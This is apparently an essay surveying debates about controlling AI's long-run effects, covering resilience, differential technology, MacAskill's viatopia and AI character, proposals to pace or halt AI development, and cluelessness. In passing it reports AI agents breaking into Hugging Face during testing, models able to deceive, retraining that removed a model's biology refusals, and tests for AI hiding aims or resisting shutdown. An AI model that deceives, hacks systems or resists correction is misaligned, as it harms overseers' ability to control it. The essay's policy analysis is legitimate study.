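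Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, but that strategy still requires a bet on how AI will develop. They reject nonproliferation policies, which keep powerful AI in the hands of a few organisations. Such policies might help contain a superintelligence, but they would also concentrate power, which worries Narayanan and Kapoor more. Spreading powerful models widely avoids that concentration but might release a system that nobody could control. They accept that a compromise between the two approaches probably won't work.

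Narayanan and Kapoor can prefer openness because they regard a catastrophe from disobedient AI as speculative. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think research could similarly show whether the danger from AI is real, and they want governments to make reducing this uncertainty a priority. Unlike an asteroid, though, AI changes while researchers study it. Developers release new systems every few weeks, and a reassuring answer about one may not hold for the next.

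Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence for slow change is also stronger for hospitals than for AI companies. They think that AI's risks come mainly from its use, so the pace of AI research matters less to them. Yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so while OpenAI was still testing them. A company can also use a new system for AI research without waiting for factories or courts to adapt. *The Future Will Be Weirder Than That*, an essay for animal advocates, relays the view of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI progress has no strict speed limits and no reason to stop short of superintelligence.

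Narayanan, in slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, sums up his advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". These two goals can conflict, because the faster businesses and governments adopt AI, the sooner they depend on it, and Collingridge expected correction to become slow and expensive at that point.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to be able to predict as far ahead as 2101. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Their successors would have to prepare again for whatever comes next.

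### Protection before power

A society can also try to change the order in which technologies arrive, by holding back dangerous ones and speeding up those that protect people. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term for this approach to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A missile shield, for example, would be more useful if it worked before rival countries built large arsenals. Someone can recognise this without knowing what the world will look like in seventy-five years.

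Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, applies the idea to superintelligence. He thinks people worry too much about whether AI will obey and too little about how much power it will give its users. Any deep understanding of nature can do harm as well as good. Quantum mechanics helped produce both computer chips and nuclear weapons, and he doubts that people could have had one without the other. Companies can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining a freely available model to give far more help with dangerous biology.

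*Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) compares managing the risks of AI to fire safety. Cities protect against fire with safer materials, alarms and inspections, and in 2014 Americans were spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. Nielsen wants similar protection against whatever AI helps people discover, which would mostly mean changing the world around AI systems rather than the systems themselves.

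Much of this work would fall to people outside the AI companies. Nielsen suggests that anyone choosing a project should ask whether it will make AI companies more powerful or build governance and defences elsewhere. The companies have a commercial reason to supply some kinds of safety. Airlines, for example, lose a lot of money when planes crash, and airline deaths per passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in fifty years. Markets are much worse at preventing harms that take decades to appear, as with asbestos, or that fall on people who never bought the product, as with air pollution. Nielsen expects many of AI's harms to be of these kinds.

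Defenders can't wait for the kind of signal an airline gets from a crash, so someone has to look for danger deliberately. Monitoring gives power to those who do it. Nielsen hopes cryptography can limit this power, for instance by letting companies that make DNA to order screen for dangerous sequences without seeing the rest of a customer's research. He admits that nobody yet knows how to monitor a whole society safely in this way.

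Biologists have made one such correction before any harm occurred. Some had been working towards creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems might therefore fail to recognise them. Many of these scientists later published a joint warning in the journal *Science* and gave up the work. Popper's reformer, who starts from existing suffering, would have had none to respond to in this case.

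People can't always tell protective technologies from dangerous ones. Paul Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. The technique made models better behaved, but it also made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, which helped start a race for more powerful AI. Nielsen believes that many people working on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong. He may be, since nobody knows how fast the companies would have moved without the technique or how badly their models would have behaved. But a planner sorting technologies into safe and dangerous in 2016 would probably have called this one safe and not foreseen its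 part in starting the race.

A reader who commented on *ASI existential risk* objected that such defences only buy time, while a superintelligence that reliably shared human aims could provide lasting protection. Nielsen doesn't believe in lasting protection, because he thinks every society, human or otherwise, will face new dangers from its own inventions and need new defences. Fire codes also only buy time, and people keep renewing them. Buying time helps much less against a technology that is cheap, enormously destructive and impossible to defend against. If such a technology is possible, the only protection may be never to develop it.

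### When small steps are too slow

Nielsen accepts that societies have usually let inventors go ahead and then dealt with the problems, and that this has worked for thousands of inventions. For example, when chemicals damaged the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out. He expects this approach to keep working for AI in the short term. In the longer term, he fears that AI will speed up discovery while institutions respond no faster, and that a single discovery may suddenly increase destructive power.

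In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb they expected to yield 6 megatons. As Nielsen recounts, it yielded 15, because a form of lithium they had believed inert contributed to the explosion. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. Eight years earlier, physicists had correctly calculated that such a bomb couldn't set fire to the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. If they had been wrong, nobody would have survived to learn from the mistake, as scientists could from the one about lithium.

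MacAskill raises a different problem in the January 2026 essay for Forethought that introduced viatopia. He sees much merit in piecemeal engineering, which he groups with the futurist Kevin Kelly's "protopianism". But he expects AI to bring many huge problems at once, and someone who simply tackles the most urgent one has no way to rank them. For example, a government might have to choose between speeding AI up to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to gain security and wisdom. A rule of relieving present suffering first would probably favour speed, even if speed made a later catastrophe more likely.

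In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) compares the method to climbing hills. A walker in thick fog who only steps uphill will reach the top of some hill, but it may be a low one, and she would have to walk down first to reach a higher one.

A follower of Popper could reply that people can rank problems by how many lives are at stake and how hard the damage would be to undo, without any idea of where society should go. That is reasonable, but it gives special weight to keeping options open, which brings it close to MacAskill's view.

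### Viatopia

MacAskill uses "viatopia" ("by way of this place") to mean a stage at which society is well placed to reach a near-best future, even if nobody can yet describe that future. Similarly, a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do can still see that an education will help, and lost hikers can climb to higher ground before they choose a direction. He rejects utopian plans because past ones have aged badly, and he expects any utopia designed today to appal later generations too.

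MacAskill bases his account of what a good stopping place would contain on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", such as health, wealth and freedom of thought, which rational people want whatever else they want. A society might likewise want certain goods whatever future its members prefer. MacAskill suggests material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

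A society could have all of these and still choose badly. A rich, peaceful dictatorship might keep its people safe while heading for a future that few of them would want. MacAskill therefore adds conditions for choosing well together. A wide range of futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should prevail over time. Decisions should help people get what they value, and nobody should be able to overturn these arrangements easily.

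He and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and works out what the best society would be. He now treats this as only one possible viatopia. The reflection might not take long, since superintelligent systems could do a great deal of reasoning quickly. Another candidate is Robert Nozick's idea of many communities that each pursue their own utopia, with everyone free to leave. The whole world would not have to agree on one answer, though somebody would still have to protect the right to leave.

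In a comment on the forum post, David Mathers asked why people who have been so bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. Part of the answer is that nobody has seen a perfect society, but historians can compare countries with and without famine, censorship or frequent wars. MacAskill's list, which he calls provisional, is still too vague to settle hard cases. Faster research would bring abundance sooner but might also raise the risk of catastrophe, and he doesn't say how much added risk to accept for earlier abundance.

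MacAskill's formal definition doesn't help much. It counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A society with an even chance of the best outcome and an even chance of extinction would therefore qualify, despite badly failing his requirement of very low catastrophic risk. For people who reject expected-value calculations, he offers a version in which a near-best outcome must be very likely and an astronomically bad one very unlikely. That version is closer to what he seems to want.

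Another commenter, Simon, asked for an example of a choice on which piecemeal reformers and viatopians would disagree, since both want abundance, safety and peace. An AI company might offer to run a country's hospitals, then its tax office, then its courts, and do each job better than the officials did. Somebody who judged each offer by its immediate benefits could accept them all, and the country might end up unable to function without the company. A viatopian would turn down one of the offers at some point so that the country still had an alternative. But Popper would probably refuse as well, because citizens can't vote a company out. MacAskill's criticism applies to a reformer who looks only at the next problem, and much less to Popper, who cared a great deal about which institutions let people correct mistakes.

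Viatopia also has to be both stable and open, and these aims can conflict. Constitutions deal with this by making a few rules hard to change so that citizens can go on changing the rest, but the people who write a constitution can protect the wrong thing. The American constitution of 1787 prevented Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and it barred any earlier amendment to that rule. Because the protection had an end date, Congress could ban the imports from 1 January 1808, although slavery itself continued for decades. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) proposes explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. They would limit the damage from bad rules, but good rules would expire too.

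### The arithmetic of survival and flourishing

MacAskill cares about what happens after humanity survives partly because of a calculation in *Better Futures*. It multiplies the chance that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe by the value of the future if it does. A catastrophe here means extinction, a takeover by AI, or anything else that destroys nearly all of the future's value. With figures close to MacAskill's own views, an 80 per cent chance of survival and a future worth 10 per cent of the best feasible one, the expected value is about 8 per cent of that best future.

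| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 8% |
| No risk of catastrophe | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Slightly better future | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
| Best feasible future | 80% | 100% | 80% |

Eliminating the risk of catastrophe would add 2 percentage points, and so would raising the value of a surviving future from 10 to 12.5 per cent. Reaching the best feasible future whenever humanity survives would add 72 points, 36 times as much. On the same figures, a society that met the formal definition of viatopia, with an expected value of 50 per cent, would have prospects about six times as good as today's.

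The result depends heavily on the assumption that a surviving future would be only 10 per cent as good as possible. If S is the chance of survival and F is the value of a surviving future as a share of the best possible, perfecting the future adds S × (1 − F), while removing the risk of extinction adds (1 − S) × F. Perfecting the future adds more whenever S is larger than F. Even with Alexander's 33 per cent chance of extinction, it would add about 18 times as much if F stayed at 10 per cent. But if F were 90 per cent and S stayed at 80 per cent, removing the risk would add more than twice as much as perfecting the future.

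MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a low figure by comparing a near-best future to an island that a ship could easily miss. MacAskill suggests that most people who imagine utopia picture a society like their own without its worst faults and with plenty of what they already want, but he thinks the best feasible futures might be far better. He defines "best feasible" as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so the scale depends on the most extreme part of a forecast. He also says that people should assume they have almost no idea what such a future would look like, which makes it hard to be confident that a surviving world would fall 90 per cent short of it. Someone who thinks that safe, free and comfortable lives for everyone would be close to the best possible outcome could reasonably choose a much higher number.

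The sum also gives a catastrophe a value of zero and leaves out futures that would be worse than nothing, such as ones full of suffering. It counts value in proportion, so a one-in-ten chance of the best future is worth as much as the certainty of one a tenth as good, though many people would prefer the certainty. It also changes one number while holding the other fixed. MacAskill points out that a world which only just avoids catastrophe is likely to be badly organised, so saving it may be worth less than the table shows. However, he accepts that people have special obligations to those alive now, which generally favour preventing catastrophes.

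Even if the figures are right, they only measure how much room there is for improvement. MacAskill concedes that nobody has established how much people can improve the long-run future in this way, and he calls this the strongest argument against his view. He claims only that the work is roughly as important as preventing catastrophes. Cutting the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 19 per cent would add as much expected value as raising the future's value from 10 to 10.125 per cent. Engineers can at least count near misses with nuclear weapons, or test whether an AI system escapes its controls. Nobody knows how to detect a change of 0.125 percentage points in the value of the far future, so people trying to improve it would have trouble learning from their mistakes.

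### AI character

In 2026 MacAskill has stressed AI character, meaning the dispositions developers train into their models, such as how honest a model is, whether it flatters its users and what it refuses to do. 80,000 Hours introduced the February interview *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* by describing AI character as a high-stakes lever that people have now but aren't using.

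Much of what MacAskill wants from a viatopia would require agreement among governments. But AI companies already shape a model's character every time they train one, by having people rate its answers or by writing down principles and training the model to follow them, and that character then affects millions of conversations. Suppose a president wants to cancel an election and asks AI systems to draft the orders and plan the arrests. Leaders have always needed clerks and soldiers for such work, and some clerks and soldiers have refused. If AI systems do the work instead, their character will partly determine whether the president meets any resistance.

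A corrigible AI system lets people correct it or switch it off, but it is hard to say how obedient such a system should be. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill wants advanced AI to have good, reflective values as well. Nielsen warns that an extremely powerful system that was only obedient could do terrible damage for a dictator or a doomsday cult. But developers may get the values wrong, and a system that held firmly to mistaken values might resist correction. A society that wants to keep its future correctable needs AI that refuses to help anyone seize power but still accepts retraining. It is unclear whether developers can reliably produce both dispositions in the same system, and who should have the authority to order the retraining.

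Nielsen's comparison with matches challenges the whole approach, because good character in one company's model does nothing about another model that an army or a criminal has retrained. But safety matches, which light only on a special surface, prevent accidents even though they don't stop arsonists. AI character could similarly reduce accidents and casual misuse while society builds defences against determined attackers. It could also matter in government, where officials would probably use the leading companies' models.

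Companies also choose their AI models' character to suit their own aims. Nielsen mentions Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company has tuned differently from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, perhaps to attract users who want something edgier. If character matters as much as MacAskill thinks, a few companies are already making important decisions that their users have no formal way to overturn.

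### Who decides

Simon suggested that well-regulated markets might be the best route to viatopia. Governments would prevent any company from controlling the only superintelligence and would tax activities that harm bystanders. A good future could then emerge from people's choices without anyone having to define it, much as Hayek would have hoped.

Ord replied that economic theory supports a weaker claim. Under ideal conditions, a competitive market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing. An economy in which billions of people remain poor can meet that condition, because helping them would cost the rich something. Another theorem shows that markets can reach the best outcome if governments first redistribute wealth, but then most of the benefit may come from the redistribution. Simon agreed that redistribution mattered but still thought existing tax and competition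 laws were a better starting point than entirely new institutions. He has a point, since people understand those laws and know how to amend them. But the laws work only while governments can enforce them against the companies that own the AI. Markets also respond to people who have money to spend now, which excludes people who haven't been born yet.

Public deliberation is difficult too. Wei Dai, another commenter on MacAskill's post, objected that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and doubted that most have the ability or philosophical tradition to reflect well on their values. He thinks viatopia may need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that is convincing enough for everyone to accept. That may be true if humanity has to find the best possible future, but avoiding irreversible mistakes should require less agreement. Appeal courts, for example,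 correct some wrongful convictions even though judges have never agreed on a theory of justice.

Mathers also noticed that the essay didn't mention the concentration of wealth or power. MacAskill discusses power elsewhere, and *Better Futures* puts preventing an autocracy first among its ways to keep options open. But a reader of Forethought's newsletter asked how the companies that make AI and the people it affects would agree before anyone made irreversible changes. Describing a good process for collective decisions doesn't give anyone the authority to run one, and the companies can keep building AI in the meantime.

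Tristan Katz argued that if superintelligence is as dangerous as MacAskill believes, people should first delay it until they can control it, and that an attractive picture of what comes afterwards might encourage them to rush. Jonas Hallgren answered that delay may not be possible, and that people respond better to a positive goal than to a prohibition. MacAskill already proposes slowing the intelligence explosion in *Better Futures*, so he and Katz differ mostly in emphasis. If institutions need years to correct a mistake and AI leaves them only months, keeping the future correctable will require slowing AI development.

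## The case for slowing down until more is known

People who want to slow AI down agree with Cowen that nobody knows what advanced AI will do, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Because some of its effects may be permanent, they would rather wait and learn. They disagree about how long to wait. Some expect superintelligence to kill everyone and want a halt, while others, including many people inside the AI companies, want development to continue more slowly.

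### When ignorance is a reason to wait

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the value of waiting in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Suppose a government can dam a valley and produce electricity worth £10 million. There is an even chance that a plant in the valley will yield a drug worth £18 million, and flooding the valley would destroy the plant. Keeping the valley for good is worth £9 million on average, £1 million less than building the dam now. Now suppose botanists could find out within a year whether the plant yields the drug, and building a year late would cost £1 million. Half the time the government would keep a valley worth £18 million, and half the time it would build the dam and gain £9 million. Waiting is therefore worth £13.5 million on average, more than either choice made today.

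The advantage of waiting disappears if engineers can later drain the valley and bring the plant back, because the government could then build now and reverse the decision later. It also disappears if the botanists learn nothing, since the government would just get its dam late. Ignorance is therefore a good reason to wait only if people can learn something useful in the time, and can still go ahead afterwards if the news is good.

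The precautionary principle expresses a similar idea. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, because every choice, including caution, carries some risk. Delay can also cause irreversible loss, as when a person dies waiting for a cure. But extinction would kill that person too, along with everyone a later cure could have saved, and this difference is the best reason for caution about AI in particular.

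### Easy and hard predictions

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute base their case on what can be predicted rather than on ignorance. They argue that some predictions are easy even when closely related ones are impossible. An ice cube in a cup of hot tea will melt, though no physicist could predict where each molecule will end up. An amateur who plays chess against a leading program can be sure she will lose, even if she can't guess its next move.

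Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know when superintelligence will arrive or how it would defeat us, but they are confident that if anyone builds it with anything like today's methods, everyone will die. Developers train an AI system until it behaves well rather than writing its aims line by line, and many different aims could produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that hardly any of those aims would leave us the land and energy we need to live if something far more capable than people pursued them. They also expect no second attempt, because a system that had defeated us would not let anyone correct it.

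An outcome is easy to predict when nearly every path leads to it, just as ice melts in hot tea wherever it lands. Part of the argument for slowing down rests on a prediction of this kind. If a system were far more capable than all of humanity and wanted something incompatible with our survival, we would probably lose, whatever it did along the way. It is harder to predict whether a superintelligence would have aims that conflict with ours. We know a chess program will try to beat us because its programmers built it to win, but a superintelligence's aims may depend on the path its developers take, including how they train it, what they can detect, and whether they stop when something looks wrong.

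Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, takes this view. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the choices of developers and governments change the odds of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei never explains why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice if it can't. The objection is fair, but the lack of a good case for safety doesn't make disaster certain.

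Yudkowsky and Soares also point to heavier-than-air flight and rockets to the Moon, which some people correctly predicted because physics allowed them. These examples support the prediction that somebody can build superintelligence, since brains show that matter can think. They give much less support to predictions about what it would do to the world, which is the kind the planner of 1951 found much harder. The prediction that an ice cube will melt also rests on many past observations, while nobody has observed a superintelligence.

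Extinction is a serious possibility, though it is hard to predict. The possibility may still justify a halt, because nobody has to be certain of a permanent disaster before trying to avoid it.

Yudkowsky and Soares propose a drastic halt, under a treaty that would ban research into more powerful AI and put advanced chips under international monitoring, perhaps starting with any group of more than eight of the best chips of 2024. They hope that people, possibly with enhanced intelligence, would use the time to learn how to build AI safely. The best sign of success would be a theory that lets researchers predict a new system's aims before they train it, and that stays accurate as systems become more capable. Unless governments agreed on a test like this, the halt might never end. Some politicians would accept that. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts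 and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI.

### Rapid change among rivals

The essay *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* gives a reason to worry about AI that doesn't depend on any particular story of how it goes wrong. It needs only two premises. The first is that AI will probably change every aspect of life faster and more dramatically than anything since our species began. The second is that rapid change is hard to steer precisely, especially when the technology is new and powerful countries, companies and AI systems have different goals. The essay concludes that the result could be very bad for people. It gives no probability and treats arguments about the exact figure as a distraction.

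The conclusion is modest and hard to deny. The first premise is stronger than it needs to be, since even a century's worth of change in a decade would badly strain courts and governments. The second premise needs more support, because nobody steered the Industrial Revolution precisely either, and people eventually benefited from it. But imprecise steering is much more dangerous if one of the possible mistakes is permanent.

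The essay recommends a civilisation that can respond sensibly to surprises, with peace, the rule of law and a deep understanding of the technology. It adds, very speculatively, that people may need many AI systems wiser than themselves to get through the period. It doesn't call for a slowdown, but if speed makes change hard to steer, slowing it down is an obvious remedy, because elections and courts run on their usual schedules. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

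On this argument, a slowdown is useful mainly because it gives governments time to build institutions. A government that used the time well would know which companies were training the most powerful systems, be able to stop a training run and have practised doing so, and have a way to reach rival governments quickly after an accident. If it could do none of these things after two years, the slowdown would only have postponed the danger.

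Governments can't build the ability to slow AI quickly, so they have to start before they know whether they will need it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that people will need this ability in many possible futures, and that if they don't prepare, they will either fail to cooperate or have to do so by much worse means.

### From a brake to a slower pace

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta, made a similar request in July 2026. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", they asked the American government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary, but they did not call for a slowdown yet (Nolan, 2026). They were concerned with automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers.

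In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, identify three claims behind the letter: that the companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously dangerous, and that having the option to slow it would help. Fist and Khan are unsure how serious the risks will prove, so they recommend measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated.

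Sam Altman gave another reason for delay at about the same time. He said society might need time to "harden" against new AI abilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). For example, hospitals could fix weaknesses in their computers before criminals had AI that could find them.

By September, Amodei wanted to start slowing down (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He had concluded that AI was advancing drastically faster because it increasingly helped build its successors. The break-in at Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that a similar group of agents could hijack computers across the entire internet within six to twelve months. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with much the same access as employees, agreeing on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then seeking agreements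 with authoritarian governments.

Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because AI models could not yet deceive people or carry out long tasks. Studying their dangers then would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can do both, and he believes that "an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the time used for more reliable operations within the companies, better alignment and testing, and progress in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

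His argument gives us reason to expect that waiting will teach us something. But if researchers learn most from models that are nearly dangerous, they have to build more dangerous ones to keep learning. A slowdown has to give them time to study each model before they build the next.

In his November essay, Amodei proposes turning this into law. He wants risk assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators and limits on AI capability that rise only as safety improves. He also suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. If each generation of models took three months to produce the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen that time by about 15 per cent, and a 90-day wait would roughly double it.

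Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report published by WPXI, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that held for all its work, the company would have to stop for about six months of every year to return to its old pace, and six weeks is about a quarter of that.

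### Measuring progress, and measuring safety

Slowing AI to a chosen pace requires a way to measure how fast it is moving. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, with lower scores being better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on a logarithmic version of the scale and GPT-4 about 0.91. Below 0.8, OpenAI's models developed powerful new abilities in mathematics and hacking.

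Pachocki expects further abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. He doesn't know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. He therefore wants developers to agree on a limit that they won't cross until they can monitor models better. Developers now monitor models partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and he wants a successor to that method. His proposal puts the precautionary argument into practice, because developers would stop at the limit before knowing which abilities come next.

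The measure can mislead, though, when models divide text differently. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, David Manheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which makes each piece easier to predict. If two models were equally good at predicting a page, but one divided it into 20 per cent more pieces, that model would score 0.70 when the other scored 0.84. A regulator might wrongly conclude that the model with the lower score was more advanced.

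Perplexity also misses improvements that developers make after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite coming out nearly three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have registered hardly any progress in that time. Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. Without such predictions, it is difficult to choose a safe limit, even though Yudkowsky can consistently call them hard and still call extinction easy to predict.

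The AI Futures Project would prefer to regulate the danger directly. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes a system in which independent assessors estimate each company's risk and the government sets a maximum, for example less than 1 per cent existential risk a month. A company that stayed at 1 per cent a month would run a risk of about 11 per cent over a year. Assessors would also need to estimate a risk on which experts now differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the AI Futures Project accepts that the system would take longer to prepare.

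Slowing development also accomplishes little if safety research doesn't improve in the meantime. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports, citing Reuters, that Pachocki didn't specify the milestone for moving past his limit, how to measure it or who would check. Researchers could test for progress by training a model to pursue a hidden aim and asking outside evaluators to find it. If the evaluators succeeded more often after a year, even with more capable models, the companies would have some evidence that safety research had improved during the delay.

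### Rivals who keep going

Donald Trump opposes slowing down because he believes "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*. Amodei also wants America to stay ahead of China. He says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead. They would therefore lose their lead if they took the extra year or two he wants, unless China also slowed down or fell further behind. He would restrict China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that China would push far beyond it.

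*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an article in The New Indian Express, describes a mathematical model of an AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the other side sprints to catch up. The country that is behind stops sprinting if it comes to fear a catastrophe more, but not if its chips are cut off. The model doesn't establish what China's leaders believe. But it suggests that showing them evidence of dangerous AI behaviour may be as important as export controls, since losing control of AI would harm China too.

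Even countries that wanted an agreement would need to check that the others were keeping it. The test-ban treaty of 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. Satellites could later count missile launchers. But from outside, a data centre training a more powerful AI system looks like one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside could tell the difference, but Mowshowitz reports that AI companies have not given their evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Governments would probably be even more reluctant to admit foreign inspectors.

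Competition from rivals is a strong objection to a long halt by one country, but a weaker one to a delay of a few months by a country that is ahead. It is also a reason to begin work on inspections now, because even a government that wants to race today may later want an agreement.

### Lives and benefits

If AI speeds up medicine, delaying it would mean that some people die who could have been saved. Amodei feels this personally because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Narayanan and Kapoor object more broadly that if AI is a normal technology, drastic measures meant to control superintelligence would make things much worse.

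Delaying more powerful models needn't delay every benefit equally. Hospitals could keep adopting existing AI, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think adoption is the slow part. Fist and Khan suggest that good preparation could eventually let AI advance and spread faster than it does today. These points apply less to cures that only a more powerful model could find, and some patients would die waiting for them. People who want a slower pace aren't asking for stasis, which Cowen would say is not an option.

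### Powers that outlast the emergency

A halt would require someone to monitor the world's advanced chips and punish anyone who breaks the rules, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that enforcement might mean bombing a data centre. These powers could outlast the halt, because governments often keep powers they took for a temporary purpose. In 1842 Robert Peel's government brought back income tax for three years, and Britain still has it. The tax formally expires each April, but Parliament always renews it. An expiry date forces a vote on a power but doesn't ensure that it ends.

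People also disagree about who should hold these powers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. An agreement to slow down could protect the leading companies from new competitors. In November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They would have the companies agree on these limits, whereas Amodei would put his in law (Diario TI, *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*).

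Laws that apply only to the largest training runs would need much less surveillance than a worldwide halt. Legislators could also set them to expire and have a body independent of the companies enforce them. These safeguards make a slower pace easier to defend than a halt that ends only when somebody proves superintelligence is safe, because nobody knows whether such a proof is possible. But if governments do nothing, power may also become concentrated in whichever company builds the most capable system first.

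### Two years of learning and seventy-five years of effects

A slowdown of a year or two would be pointless if its purpose were to foresee what AI will have done by 2101. If the planner of 1951 had delayed computers for two years to study their effects, she would not have discovered social media.

The purpose of slowing down is to avoid mistakes that nobody could undo. An anaesthetist asks about allergies to help the patient survive the operation, and she can do this without knowing how the patient will spend the next forty years. Similarly, researchers can test whether an AI system hides its aims, tries to stop people switching it off, or could help an amateur make a deadly virus. These tests concern possible disasters in the next few years and don't require a forecast for 2101. If people avoid those disasters, their successors can deal with later problems when they know more about them.

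Slowing down works best when the dangerous step happens at a recognisable time. Once a company publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, it can't recall the copies that other people have made. Testing before publication could prevent a permanent mistake. Gradual changes are much harder to protect against. A country that handed its public services to an AI company one at a time might never make a single decision that seemed irreversible, and two years of laboratory tests probably wouldn't reveal the danger.

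## The case that long-run effects escape anyone's control

Sceptics doubt that anyone alive today can choose how AI will have changed the world by 2101, whether by delaying it, passing laws or training models to behave well. Some think nobody can tell which actions will do more good than harm in the end. Others expect later events to override whatever people do now. Still others think competition will determine which companies, countries and AI systems survive, regardless of what anyone intends. These arguments don't depend on one another, so each needs its own answer.

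### Cluelessness

In *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000), the philosopher James Lenman imagines a bandit in ancient Germany who kills everyone in a village except one pregnant woman, whom he spares on a whim. About two thousand years later, one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. Sparing her was obviously right by ordinary standards, but its consequences may have been disastrous, and the bandit could not have known that. Lenman thinks we are all in the bandit's position, because nobody can foresee most of the consequences of their actions. Philosophers call this cluelessness, meaning that we have no adequate basis for judging whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad.

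Even trivial actions can have enormous effects, because they change who is born. Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), describes someone who stops on the way home to help an old woman across the road. Both of them then get everywhere slightly later, and they delay other people by a few seconds. Some of those people will conceive a child that day, and a delay of seconds almost certainly changes which sperm fertilises the egg. Everything that child and its descendants do then depends partly on the decision to stop. A major AI law that took effect in 2027 would disturb far more lives, and by 2101 most people alive might be individuals who would not otherwise have existed.

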